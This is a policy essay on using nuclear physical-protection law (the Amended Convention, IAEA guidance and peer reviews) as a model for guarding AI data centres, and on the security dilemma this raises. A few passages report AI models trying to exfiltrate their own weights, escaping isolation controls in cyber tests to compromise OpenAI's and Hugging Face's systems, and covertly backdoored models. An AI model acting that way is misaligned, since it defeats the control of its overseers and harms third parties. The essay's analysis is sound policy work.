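# Nuclear physical-protection rules as a model for legitimate security at AI sites

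## Why guarding an AI site can look like a threat

Physical protection means measures to stop people from stealing or sabotaging material or a facility, such as barriers, guards, staff vetting, access control and plans for responding to intruders. A 2005 amendment broadened the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, and the amended version (the Amended Convention, in force since 8 May 2016) requires its members to guard nuclear material and facilities. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that promotes and inspects the peaceful use of nuclear energy, publishes guidance on how to do so. Many people assume that a government can put a fence and armed guards around a reactor without alarming its neighbours, but that assumption needs checking against cases such as Iran's.

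AI has no such treaty. An AI site is a data centre or laboratory where developers train, store or run the most capable AI models, which makes it a target for theft and sabotage. Both the AI industry and its critics have called for stronger guarding. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, for example, recommends that governments require developers to secure the systems they control. But some strategists expect the most capable AI to give its owner a lasting advantage over every other state. A government that shares this expectation may see heavy guarding at a rival's AI site as either an ordinary precaution or the first stage of a bid for that advantage, which it would want to stop.

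### What an AI site holds

Model weights are the most valuable thing on the site and the easiest to carry. They are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, so whoever copies them has the model. A trillion such numbers, stored at one byte each, take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) puts the cost of training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, data and engineering. It warns that a state that stole the weights could erase years of a competitor's lead and make the race between them worse. Many of the developer's limits on what a model will do for its users are in the weights themselves, so a thief can also remove those limits and pass the altered model on.

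Research secrets are less clearly defined and include training methods, design choices and records of failed experiments. They let a competitor skip the expensive part of the work even without the finished model.

An AI site also has to protect its chips, the specialised processors that do the computing. The United States restricts their export, which makes them worth smuggling, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes audits of the largest data centres partly to show that nobody has diverted any. Thousands of chips are hard to steal at once but much easier to disable. A rival who wants to slow a project down rather than copy it would attack the chips or the power supply, not the weights.

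### Theft, sabotage and attack

At an AI site, theft means taking or copying weights, secrets or chips without permission. Sabotage means that an insider or intruder damages or secretly alters a model, its training or the equipment. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on how states might deter one another's bids for dominance in AI, describes how insiders planted or extorted by a foreign service could tamper with weights or training data, while hackers quietly degrade the training run so that the finished model performs worse than expected. The paper compares this to Stuxnet, the computer worm aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment programme. *AI Integrity* (2026) gives the military example of an autonomous drone that behaves normally in every test and then fails to engage any target that carries the enemy's markers.

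An attack is a state's open use of its armed forces or cyber forces to disable a site, such as a missile strike. Hardening means making a site able to survive an attack, for example through deep burial or air defence. It overlaps with physical protection less than one might expect, because guards and vetting can't stop a missile and burying a site doesn't protect it from a bribed engineer.

States launch attacks, but they also steal and sabotage, as criminals do. *AI Integrity* ranks states as the most likely to tamper covertly with models and insiders as moderately likely, while noting that the two overlap when an intelligence service recruits a company's staff. Senior executives are a particular risk because they can often override the security controls. States hold back mainly because they fear getting caught and facing diplomatic costs and possible retaliation. A site with good defences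 against theft and sabotage will therefore unavoidably have good defences against the agents of rival governments too.

Some of the danger comes from the AI models themselves. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists harms that a developer should report on, including models trying to copy their own weights out of the company or sabotage the training of their successors. In a milder case, OpenAI has disclosed that during internal cybersecurity tests, with some restrictions relaxed, its models got around the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which nobody had instructed them to target. A developer may therefore cut a site off from the outside world to keep a model in, as well as to keep people out.

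### What thieves have taken so far

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, although intruders had breached AI companies in other ways.

In September 2026, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of industrial-scale "distillation", which means training a new model on the answers of an existing one. According to their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the firms extracted billions of tokens (fragments of text) from American models through millions of requests, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. Distillation copies a good part of a model's ability without taking its weights. Physical protection doesn't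 help against it, because the copier gets access as a customer.

In the other episode, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling firms used a flaw at outside vendors to obtain an access key to Anthropic's models. For roughly two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models. Anthropic learned of the breach from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took model weights or reached the core networks.

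Careful accounting will reveal a theft of uranium, but a theft of AI model weights might stay secret for years because the thief copies them and leaves the originals in place. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) relays a Financial Times account of assessments that put both companies at or below the third of five security levels on a scale devised by RAND, an American research institute. That is probably enough against criminals but not against a capable state. Anthropic objects that RAND made its assessment without access to the company's internal systems, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Yet Anthropic's own risk report of August 2026 treats state attackers who use previously unknown software flaws as "out of scope" for its current defences. On this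 evidence, a government has a good, innocent reason to tighten security at its AI sites.

### The security dilemma

The trouble is that a rival cannot see the reason. It sees the guards.

Political scientists use the term "security dilemma" for a situation in which one state takes measures for its own safety, and another becomes less safe, or fears that it has, and responds in kind. Both end up worse off, though neither wanted a fight. The dilemma exists because no authority above states can enforce their promises. *The GPT Dilemma* (2024) applies the idea to general-purpose AI models. It follows the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued in 1978 that the dilemma's severity depends on whether taking territory is harder than holding it and whether a state can tell another's offensive capabilities from its defensive ones. When attackers have the advantage and states cannot make that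 distinction, even states that want only to be left alone have reason to arm.

Suppose a government moves a training cluster (thousands of chips that work together to train one model) into a guarded compound, cuts its outside network links and puts part of it underground. Officials in a rival country must decide whether the government is trying to prevent theft or preparing to ignore their objections.

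A rival learns little from seeing guards at an AI site, since any valuable site has them. A lack of outside network links is harder to interpret. Mehta reports that Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied OpenAI's and Anthropic's practices, recommends isolating systems from external networks and restricting what employees can access to protect against state hackers. A developer would take the same measures to contain a model that might try to escape. But a cluster with no outside links cannot serve customers, which makes an ordinary commercial purpose somewhat less likely, and a rival may not be reassured to learn that the model inside needs containing.

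Burial is the hardest security measure to interpret. It protects against theft little better than a well-guarded building above ground, and its obvious use is against bombs and missiles. *Superintelligence Strategy* says that a state seeking an AI monopoly might build its data centres underground, at a total cost of several hundred billion dollars, because defenders cannot currently protect surface sites from hypersonic missiles. But a government that doesn't want a monopoly and only expects an unprovoked strike would also build underground.

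A state cannot tell whether another state's AI site is a threat by inspecting the hardware from a distance, because the same chips can train a model for hospitals and a model for breaking into power grids. *The GPT Dilemma* raises the question of whether a state should interpret another's computing resources as offensive or defensive, and notes that it is already difficult to tell civilian capabilities from military ones.

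The problem in the AI case is worse than a misunderstanding about motives. The guards and severed cables take away the rival's means of spying on the site and sabotaging it, whatever the government intended. The rival's officials might believe the government's explanation and still worry, because intentions can change within a week and the site will still be protected.

### Breakout

The worst case the officials have in mind is what the nuclear field calls "breakout". A state that already has the equipment and material, usually for a stated peaceful purpose, uses them to make a bomb and tries to finish before anyone can stop it. Analysts often speak of "breakout time", the time a state would need to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb. For AI, breakout means a bid for a lead so large that rivals could not answer it. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls such a lead a "strategic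 monopoly".

The nuclear analogy is useful but loose. Inspectors can weigh the uranium needed for a bomb, but no government or company has set an equivalent quantity for AI. It is not obvious that anyone could, because an AI lead depends on what everyone else has. Observers therefore have to rely on indirect signs, such as the size of a cluster, who works there, and who its customers are. A site's protection is another sign, and a natural one to worry about, because a government planning a breakout would want a site that could withstand sabotage and missiles while the work went on.

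### Protection, safeguards and safety

Nuclear officials keep apart three activities that outsiders tend to run together. Physical protection stops people from stealing or sabotaging nuclear material or a nuclear facility. Safeguards are the accounting and inspection by which the IAEA checks whether a state diverts declared nuclear material or hides nuclear activity. Safety is the prevention of accidents and the limiting of harm when one happens. (AI companies use "safeguards" for something else entirely, the filters and refusals that limit what a model will do.)

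The most important difference here is that protection guards against outsiders and disloyal staff and assumes the state itself is honest, while safeguards test that assumption. A state could be making bombs in the best-protected enrichment plant in the world, and a perfect security rating would not show whether it was.

### Could a duty make protection unremarkable?

Nuclear protection rules might still help with the officials' problem. An agreed duty to protect AI sites might make some security measures unremarkable, so that a rival would learn something only from measures that go beyond the duty.

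A numerical example shows how this could work. Suppose the rival initially sees a 10% chance that the government is planning a breakout. It believes that a government with such a plan would have a 90% chance of isolating its cluster, and a government with ordinary aims a 30% chance. If the rival sees an isolated cluster, it should raise its estimate to 25%, because the probability of both a planned breakout and isolation is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the total probability of isolation is 0.09 + (0.9 × 0.3) = 0.36. If every government accepted a duty to isolate such clusters and complied, isolation would be equally likely whatever the government was planning, and the estimate would stay at 10%. Burial would remain informative because the duty does not require it. If 50% of governments planning a breakout would bury a cluster, and only 5% of the others would, seeing a buried cluster would raise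 the estimate from 10% to about 53%.

The numbers are invented, but they make two conditions clear. Governments with ordinary aims must comply with the duty, because if most of them neglect it, isolation remains as suspicious as before. The duty must also exclude burying sites. Otherwise burial would no longer be a warning sign, and a government planning a breakout could bury its site with everyone's approval. The calculation covers only what the rival believes, so it doesn't address a rival's objection to losing the ability to interfere.

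Supporters of a nuclear-style duty to protect AI sites hold that common rules would keep out thieves and saboteurs and let rivals treat routine protection as no cause for alarm. Others see heavy protection as the threat, because peace may depend on each side's ability to sabotage a rival's bid for dominance, as in the proposed deterrence regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A third view is that protection reassures rivals only when someone else can inspect it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) leans toward this view, proposing that developers confine weights to a few sites whose very strong security another party can verify.

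## What the nuclear protection rules require

The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, adopted in 1979, originally dealt mostly with shipments. The original text, reproduced in the NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Security* (2026), required members to protect civilian nuclear material in transit between countries. Members also had to make its theft a crime and help one another recover it, even when it was stolen from a domestic store. But no article required governments to guard domestic stores, and none dealt with facilities.

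The 2005 Amendment, which states negotiated largely out of fear of terrorism, extended the duty to material at rest and to the buildings that hold it. The OECD NEA's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* lists 138 members, including Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community. Eight of the nine nuclear-armed states are members, among them China, Russia and the United States. North Korea, the ninth, is not a member, and neither is Iran. A state can belong to the original Convention without accepting the Amendment, and some have taken years to accept it. Mongolia ratified the Amendment only in April 2025, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Security Report 2025* (2025).

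### The duty to guard

The central provision is Article 2A. In the consolidated text in the Centre for International Law's *2005 Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2005), it requires each member to establish and maintain an appropriate protection regime for the nuclear material and facilities under its jurisdiction. The regime has four aims:

- to protect material against theft in use, storage and transport;
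- to locate missing or stolen material quickly and, where appropriate, recover it;
- to protect material and facilities against sabotage;
- to limit the radiological consequences if sabotage happens anyway.

Recovering stolen plutonium is a sensible aim, because the thief has to keep it somewhere and the owner no longer has it. Recovering stolen model weights would be a much weaker aim, because the owner could get one copy back without learning how many others exist.

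To meet these aims, a member must have laws and regulations on physical protection and a competent authority, usually the nuclear regulator, to apply them. It must also take any other appropriate measures. Article 2A lists twelve Fundamental Principles, lettered A to L, which members must apply "insofar as is reasonable and practicable".

| Principle | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| A. Responsibility of the state | The state alone is responsible for the protection regime within its borders. |
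| B. International transport | The state stays responsible for a shipment until another state properly takes over. |
| C. Laws and regulation | The state sets requirements, licenses operators, inspects them and penalises breaches. |
| D. Competent authority | The regulator has enough power, money and staff, and is independent of bodies that promote or use nuclear energy. |
| E. Licence holders | Operators and shippers have the prime responsibility for putting the measures into practice. |
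| F. Security culture | Every organisation involved gives security due priority. |
| G. Threat | Protection follows the state's current evaluation of the threat. |
| H. Graded approach | Requirements reflect the threat, the material's attractiveness and nature, and the possible harm. |
| I. Defence in depth | An adversary has to get past several layers and methods of protection. |
| J. Quality assurance | Quality programmes give confidence that the measures meet the requirements. |
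| K. Contingency plans | Operators and authorities prepare and rehearse responses to theft and sabotage. |
| L. Confidentiality | The state protects information that could help someone defeat the protection. |

A member with no nuclear security law is plainly in breach, but the qualifier allows a member whose guards are few and badly trained to argue that better ones were not practicable. Members can also exempt material that they reasonably judge too small in quantity or too unattractive to need the full regime, provided that someone still looks after it prudently.

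### Threat, grading, layers and secrecy

Principle G lets each state decide which attackers its sites must withstand, so two members with identical reactors can reach very different answers. India reviewed the threat to its nuclear sites in 2009, after militants attacked Mumbai in November 2008, and a country with no such history might reasonably settle for fewer guards. Matching protection to the local threat is good security practice, but it makes it harder for a rival to tell what normal protection looks like, because the treaty contains no single standard by which an outsider could call a site over-protected.

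Under the graded approach of Principle H, a state has to consider theft and sabotage separately, because the risk of one can be high where the risk of the other is low. A few kilograms of separated plutonium in a laboratory would be very valuable to a bomb-maker. Spent fuel from a power reactor is a poor target for a thief, who would get a dangerous dose of radiation carrying it off, but a saboteur might use it to contaminate the surroundings. The laboratory needs its strongest measures around the material, while the power plant also has to protect the pumps and cables that keep its fuel cool.

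Grading identifies where a state needs more protection but sets no upper limit. A member could put an ordinary reactor under a mountain and still comply with the Amended Convention. The nuclear rules therefore supply only half of what the probability example in the previous section called for. They can make a basic level of guarding routine, but they don't classify burial or air defence as more than a state is required to do.

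Principle I, defence in depth, lists personnel and organisational measures alongside structural ones. An example with invented figures shows why. Suppose a store has three independent layers of protection (a fence with sensors, a locked vault and a rule that two people must be present whenever anyone handles the material), and each stops 80% of thieves. An outsider has to get past all three, and the chance of doing so is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If the thief is an employee whose pass opens the gate and the vault, only the two-person rule is left, so the chance rises to 20%, and a second fence would not lower it.

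Principle L, on confidentiality, requires the state to keep secret any details that would help an intruder, such as a plan of the guard posts. Article 6 extends this to dealings between members of the treaty. No member has to hand over information if doing so would break its own law or put at risk its national security or the protection of its sites, and a member that receives information in confidence needs the sender's consent before passing it on. Article 14, however, requires members to report the laws and regulations by which they carry out the treaty, and the Director General of the IAEA circulates them. A neighbour can therefore read the rule that a store must have guards, but has no right to learn how many there are or what they are preparing for.

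### What counts as sabotage

The treaty defines sabotage as any deliberate act against a nuclear facility or nuclear material that could, directly or indirectly, endanger staff, the public or the environment through exposure to radiation or a release of radioactive substances. The act doesn't have to harm anyone. An intruder who disables a reactor's cooling system commits sabotage, but one who wrecks the turbines and leaves the reactor safely shut down probably doesn't, even if the repairs are expensive, because the danger must be radiological. Similarly, a building that holds nuclear material counts as a nuclear facility only if damage or interference could release significant amounts of radiation or radioactive material.

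AI rules that copied this wording would have to replace the radiation test. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes covertly degrading a training run, which would leave the developer with a disappointing model but would not endanger bystanders.

The definition of AI sabotage affects whose interests a duty to prevent it would serve. Radioactive material can drift across a border, so a country has a selfish reason to want its neighbour's reactor well guarded, even if the two governments dislike each other. It may have no such reason to want a rival's training run to succeed. A definition that covered only dangers to the public, such as the removal of a model's limits on helping with weapons, would preserve some of that shared interest, but it would exclude much of what developers want to protect.

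### Warnings and crimes

Article 5 requires each member to name a point of contact. After a theft of nuclear material, or a credible threat of one, a member must take appropriate steps as soon as possible to inform the states that seem to be concerned. If a state asks for help recovering its material, members must help to the maximum feasible extent under their own laws, and they must return any material they recover.

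The Amendment added duties about sabotage, which are worded more loosely. A member that knows of a credible threat to a facility in another country must decide on appropriate steps to inform that country. If saboteurs strike one of its own facilities, it must take steps to inform any countries the radiation is likely to affect. It may ask other members for assistance, and they must promptly say whether they can give it, but they may decline.

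Article 7 concerns individuals. It requires each member to make certain acts crimes under its own law, with penalties that reflect how grave they are:

- handling nuclear material without lawful authority in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, death, serious injury or substantial damage to property or the environment;
- stealing nuclear material, or getting it by embezzlement or fraud;
- moving it into or out of a country without lawful authority;
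- attacking a nuclear facility or interfering with its operation, with the intention of causing serious harm through radiation or the knowledge that such harm is likely;
- demanding nuclear material by force or intimidation, or threatening to use it to cause serious harm.

It is also a crime to attempt most of these acts, to organise or take part in them, or to knowingly contribute to them as part of a group. The offences of smuggling and attacking facilities were new in 2005. The provision on attacks excludes acts that comply with the law of the country where the facility is located, so a government can shut down or dismantle its own plant without making its engineers criminally liable.

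A member that finds a suspect on its territory must either extradite the person or send the case to its own prosecutors, "without exception whatsoever". Since the Amendment, a member can't refuse extradition merely because the crime was political. It can still refuse if it has substantial grounds for believing that the request is a pretext for persecuting someone over race, religion, nationality, ethnic origin or political opinion.

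### What the treaty leaves out

Article 2 limits all of this in four ways that matter for any AI version.

Responsibility for a protection regime "rests entirely" with the state concerned, and Principle A repeats those words. Neither other members nor the IAEA can order a state to add guards.

The Convention applies to material and facilities in peaceful use. It excludes nuclear material that a state uses or retains for military purposes, and any nuclear facility containing such material. The preamble records an understanding that states will protect their military stocks stringently, but it provides no way to confirm that they do. The Convention also has no procedure for deciding whether a site's purpose is peaceful, a gap that would matter much more for AI.

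The Convention also largely excludes armed forces. It does not govern their actions during an armed conflict, which fall under the law of war. It also does not govern the official duties of a state's military at other times, to the extent that other rules of international law cover them. The offences in Article 7 therefore apply much more readily to thieves than to a foreign air force.

Under the last limit, nobody may read the Convention as authorising the use or threat of force against peaceful nuclear material or facilities. The clause only means that an attacker cannot use the Convention as a justification, though people sometimes mistake it for a ban on attacking reactors. Any such ban has to come from other law, such as the United Nations Charter. The Convention's preamble repeats the Charter's general rule against the threat or use of force.

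### The IAEA's recommendations

The Amended Convention does not specify practical details such as how high to build a fence. For that kind of guidance, states turn to the IAEA's recommendations, known to specialists as INFCIRC/225. The current version is Revision 5, the IAEA's *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2011). The IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2024) sets out the project for its replacement, Revision 6, and The Foreign Service Journal (2026) described the update as still in progress this spring.

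The recommendations are not binding by themselves, but Lackner (2025), in *Recommendations for the ongoing revision of IAEA NSS No 13*, explains that some countries write them into national regulations and that many bilateral agreements refer to them. Some of those agreements also require the parties to follow all future revisions. A country that buys nuclear material or equipment on such terms has in effect made the guidance compulsory for itself. In other countries, Lackner reports, many regulators say that their states follow the spirit of the document but not its exact wording. This is especially common in advanced nuclear states, where the regulator may set a result that the operator must achieve and let the operator choose the equipment.

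Revision 5 is dated in its treatment of computers. Lackner finds that it mentions cyber attack in only two places and never uses the term "computer security". More specialised IAEA guidance addresses some of what is missing. But the most authoritative document is still weakest on computer security, which would matter most at an AI site because a thief may never come near the building.

Two questions drive the measures in the recommendations: what a site holds, and who might come for it.

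### Material categories

Annex II of the Convention sorts nuclear material into three categories by type and weight, with Category I the most sensitive. The recommendations use the same scheme. The table gives the thresholds for unirradiated material, meaning material that has not been in a reactor or has come out only weakly radioactive. Uranium-235 is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction in most reactors, and enrichment raises its share of the uranium. The weights are for the uranium-235 alone.

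| Material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 2 kg or more | Over 500 g, under 2 kg | Over 15 g, up to 500 g |
| Uranium-233 | 2 kg or more | Over 500 g, under 2 kg | Over 15 g, up to 500 g |
| Uranium-235, enriched to 20% or more | 5 kg or more | Over 1 kg, under 5 kg | Over 15 g, up to 1 kg |
| Uranium-235, enriched to between 10% and 20% | None | 10 kg or more | Over 1 kg, under 10 kg |
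| Uranium-235, enriched to less than 10% | None | None | 10 kg or more |

The category depends on enrichment as well as weight. A plant with 30 kg of uranium enriched to 20% has 6 kg of uranium-235, which puts it in Category I. The same 6 kg in uranium enriched to 15% would be in Category III. Most spent reactor fuel goes into Category II. More sensitive fuel may drop one category while its radiation exceeds 1 gray per hour at one metre, which would give an unshielded thief a life-threatening dose within hours.

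Suppose a laboratory wants to send 2.5 kg of separated plutonium to a fuel plant abroad. The treaty excludes plutonium that is more than 80% plutonium-238, an isotope useful for powering spacecraft, so the laboratory checks the composition and finds that its stock is covered. The plutonium is unirradiated and weighs more than 2 kg, so it falls into Category I.

Annex I then sets out how the plutonium must be protected. If it is stored during the journey, the store must have a physical barrier with few entrances, all of them controlled, and constant surveillance. Only people who have been checked for trustworthiness may enter, and the guards must be in close communication with a response force. In transit, escorts must watch the shipment constantly and be able to reach a response force. The sender, receiver and carrier have to agree beforehand on when, where and how responsibility for the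 shipment is transferred. The exporting government may not let the plutonium leave until it has assurances of this protection for the whole journey.

A smaller shipment would need less protection. At 1.5 kg, the plutonium would be in Category II, so Annex I would no longer require vetted staff or a link to a response force at the storage site, but it would still require the barrier and surveillance. At 300 g, it would be in Category III and need only an area with controlled access. For 10 g, the treaty calls only for prudent management.

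Annex I binds members only for international transport, so the laboratory's own store comes under the general duty in Article 2A. The national regulator sets the detailed measures, usually in consultation with INFCIRC/225. For Category I material, INFCIRC/225 recommends that the fenced and guarded area contain an inner area with its own entry controls.

### The design basis threat

The category reflects how much the plutonium matters. To judge whether the vault door is thick enough, the regulator uses a design basis threat, the official description of the attackers a facility must be able to defeat, including their number, weapons, tools and skills, and whether they have help from an insider. In India, each facility derives its own version from a national one, designs its protection to match and seeks the regulator's agreement.

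Suppose the design basis threat for the laboratory is six armed intruders with power tools. After sensors at the fence raise the alarm, the intruders need 2 minutes to reach the vault and 10 minutes to cut through the door. The design works because the response force arrives 8 minutes after the alarm, 4 minutes before the intruders would get through the door.

A year later, the state learns that local militants have obtained explosives and revises the threat. Explosives open the door in 3 minutes, so the intruders now reach the plutonium 5 minutes after the alarm, and the response force arrives 3 minutes too late. The operator can fit a stronger door, move the responders closer, or put sensors further out. Sensors that detect the intruders 4 minutes earlier would give the responders 9 minutes, which is just enough. Designers generally want to detect intruders as far from the target as possible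 and delay them close to it, because a barrier helps the responders only after the intruders have been detected.

Someone watching the laboratory by satellite would see the new door arrive and the guards move closer within a few months, even though the laboratory's work had not changed. These changes happen because the state has revised its assessment of the threat, which it will probably keep secret. Outside observers would have the same trouble explaining security changes at an AI site.

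The guidance also makes physical protection hard to distinguish from hardening. According to Lackner, Revision 5 has a paragraph on airborne threats and attacks from a distance. A state that includes such attacks in its design basis threat could reinforce a roof and describe the work as ordinary compliance. It is less clear whether the same reasoning could cover a rival state's missiles.

RAND's five security levels for AI developers resemble a series of design basis threats, since each is defined by the attackers a developer should be able to stop. AI has no agreed counterpart to Annex II's categories of nuclear material, which are clear enough that even inspectors from mutually hostile countries would put a container of plutonium in the same one.

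### Who checks

States do most of the checking themselves. Principle C calls on each state to inspect its own nuclear facilities and transports, with effective sanctions for operators who fall short. Principle D says the regulator should be independent of whoever promotes or uses nuclear energy. This independence protects against a ministry that puts building reactors ahead of paying for guards. It does less to reassure a foreign government that doubts the state's intentions, because the inspectors still work for that state.

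Foreign experts review a country's physical protection only if that country invites them. The IAEA has organized these reviews since 1996 through its International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS). The host country chooses from five modules, which cover national regulation, nuclear facilities, transport, the security of radioactive material and computer security. The team visits sites, compares what it finds with IAEA guidance and international good practice, and makes confidential recommendations. The host can request a follow-up mission to review its response.

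The IAEA's *Strengthening Global Nuclear Security Through IPPAS Missions* (2025) reports that more than 60 countries have hosted an IPPAS mission and that the 100th took place in Zambia in 2023. The agency completed another five between July 2024 and June 2025, bringing the total to at least 105. The IAEA counts 60 of the first 100 missions in Europe and only two in North America. Twenty-two of the 100 were follow-ups.

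These numbers show that many governments will let foreigners examine their nuclear security, including some with much to protect from theft. The United States has hosted a mission that visited a reactor facility at Sandia National Laboratories, which also does nuclear weapons work. But the host decides when the team comes and which modules it covers, and a rival has no right to see the findings. The IAEA keeps a database of more than 500 good practices from the missions, which it shares with government-designated officials. Countries contribute voluntarily, and the database includes only successes.

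The Amended Convention does not provide for international inspections. IAEA safeguards inspectors enter many of the plants the Convention covers, but they do so under separate agreements, and their job does not include testing the guards.

Article 16 of the treaty required members to hold a conference five years after the Amendment took effect, to review how they were carrying out the treaty and whether its text was still adequate. They held it in 2022. A majority of members can call further conferences at least five years apart, and the next is due in Vienna in April 2027. The conferences can discuss general problems, but Article 16 gives them no power to inspect a site or punish a member.

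A government that believes another member is neglecting its duties can start a dispute under Article 17. The two governments must first try to settle it by negotiation or other peaceful means. If they fail, either can take the case to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, unless one of them opted out of those procedures when it joined.

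## How states came to accept nuclear protection as a duty

The IAEA first published recommendations on guarding nuclear material in 1972, but the treaty duty to guard domestic sites took effect only in 2016. The reasons governments came to accept that duty over those 44 years matter for AI, because they may apply only to uranium and plutonium.

### Recommendations and the 1979 treaty

The officials behind the early recommendations worried more about terrorists and criminals than about governments. Mangan and Kessler, from Sandia National Laboratories and the US State Department, trace the work to concern in the 1970s about "sub-national threats" to civil nuclear activities. The IAEA could only advise. Ha-Vinh's *Physically protecting nuclear materials in transport* explains that the agency's founding statute made it responsible only for nuclear material in its own custody, and that the stockpile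 the statute foresaw was never established.

Exporting countries put some pressure on governments to follow the IAEA's recommendations. Morawiecki reports in *The IAEA's Role in Promoting Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Facilities* that in early 1978 a group of 16 states made adequate protection a condition of exporting nuclear material and equipment, with minimum levels that matched the IAEA's. Pakistan had already promised in March 1977 to follow the recommendations, in an agreement covering uranium from Niger. A government that wanted the uranium had a reason to pay for guards even if it wasn't worried about theft. But such agreements gave the IAEA little more than a right to receive information and be consulted.

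The United States wanted a general treaty, and its draft of June 1977 covered facilities as well as material and shipments. Thirty-six states met in Vienna that autumn to discuss it. They made progress on the technical and legal details but could not agree on whether the treaty should apply to material used or stored domestically. A second session in April 1978 did not resolve the disagreement. The 1979 text set protection standards only for international transport.

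According to NTI (the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation), the 1979 treaty's protection rules were narrow in scope because states considered physical protection a domestic matter. Guarding a store involves deciding who may carry guns, whom to vet and what to keep secret, and governments are reluctant to let foreigners make those decisions. They were more willing to accept duties under criminal law, which set no standards for their guards. The treaty required them to punish the theft of nuclear material even from a domestic store, an approach that Ha-Vinh likens to earlier treaties against aircraft hijacking.

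### Smuggling and the attacks of 11 September

The collapse of the Soviet Union weakened the argument that domestic protection was nobody else's business. In 1992, an engineer at a nuclear research plant in Podolsk, near Moscow, took home about 1.5 kg of weapon-grade uranium in amounts small enough to pass as normal processing losses. Two years later, German police seized plutonium from a passenger who had flown from Moscow to Munich. *Preventing a Nuclear 9/11*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that the IAEA documented 18 thefts of weapon-usable material. Bunn (2000) notes in *Raising International Standards for Protecting Nuclear Materials from Theft and Sabotage* that the Soviet break-up focused attention on "loose nukes", but warns that insecure material was a risk elsewhere too.

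Many states still resisted binding standards. The Arms Control Association describes the IAEA's standards from this period as voluntary unless a supplier of nuclear material insisted on them. Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, hinted in 1993 that he would prefer compulsory standards.

Work on the Amendment began before the attacks of 11 September 2001. In 1999 the IAEA's Director General convened experts to consider revising the treaty, and in May 2001 they concluded that there was a clear need for stronger rules. In early September, a few days before the attacks, he assembled a second group to draft an amendment. That same month, according to DFAT's *Developments in the IAEA's Nuclear Security Series and Physical Protection Guidance Document*, the agency's board adopted the twelve principles that later went into Article 2A.

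The attacks won over doubters. In a statement in the IAEA's official record of the 2005 conference, France acknowledged that not everyone had at first been convinced that an amendment was needed, and said that the terrorist threat "changed things". The attacks also drew attention to sabotage. In *Guarding Nuclear Reactors and Material From Terrorists and Thieves*, Bunn and Steinhausler ask how many people would have died if hijackers had flown an airliner loaded with fuel into a reactor.

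### What governments refused to accept

France's statement also gives the frankest account of what governments would not agree to. The first group of experts ruled out coverage of military material, regular reports on how members carried out the treaty, peer review of their protection, and making the IAEA's recommendations binding. France's reasons were that the state has primary responsibility for security, that its plans for dealing with attackers are secret, and that some countries, including France, do military nuclear work. It added that provisions conceivable in nuclear safety treaties were not acceptable for security.

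Operators can share safety problems more openly than security problems. Members of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a 1994 treaty on preventing reactor accidents, submit reports on their power plants for other members to review. If one operator reports a faulty valve, others can check their own. A report of a gap in guard patrols could also help other operators, but it would help a thief more.

The United States led the campaign for the Amendment but guarded its own freedom of action as closely as any other state. A State Department official told the Senate that flexible wording on the twelve principles had been a "bottom-line requirement" for Washington, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Amendment to the Convention on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2008). Several countries tried to extend the Amendment to military material and facilities, but the negotiators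 explicitly excluded both. American officials also testified that the Amendment would require no new security regulations, because existing US practice already satisfied it. Argentina had wanted an even weaker text, under which states would only have to have "regard" to the principles rather than apply them.

The hardest argument in 2005 was about foreign armies. The draft exempted much of what a state's armed forces do, and Mexico objected that if a soldier sabotaged a reactor in peacetime, other members could not use the treaty to seek extradition. Brazil and Cuba shared the concern. China proposed a compromise clause saying that nobody may read the treaty as authorising force against peaceful sites, and Russia said this compromise was the main reason agreement had become possible. Mexico also wanted the text to call peacetime attacks illegal, but did not succeed. On 8 July, the day after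 the London bombings, Mexico dropped its last objection to the preamble and the conference adopted the Amendment by consensus.

Pakistan joined the consensus but said that a protection regime is truly effective only if it prevents all attacks, whoever carries them out. So several governments at the conference saw foreign armed forces as part of the threat to nuclear sites. The conference could agree on a duty to guard against terrorists because it left attacks by armed forces largely to other law.

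### Eleven years to take effect

Representatives of 82 states signed the conference's final document, but signing did not commit them to the new rules. The Amendment needed acceptance by two-thirds of the Convention's members, and only 17 had accepted it by July 2008.

The number of acceptances required also rose. The threshold was two-thirds of the states in the original Convention, or 74 of 111 in July 2005. More states kept joining the Convention, often without accepting the Amendment at the same time, so by 2016 the requirement had risen to 102. The Amendment had 89 acceptances in October 2015, which would have been more than enough under the 2005 membership.

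India, Russia and China had all accepted the 2005 amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material by the end of 2009. The United States followed only in July 2015, because it waited for Congress to pass the necessary criminal legislation. None of these rivals seems to have waited for the others to be bound. A state that guards its plutonium is safer from thieves even if its rival does nothing, so it has less reason to wait than in arms control, where disarming alone may put it in danger.

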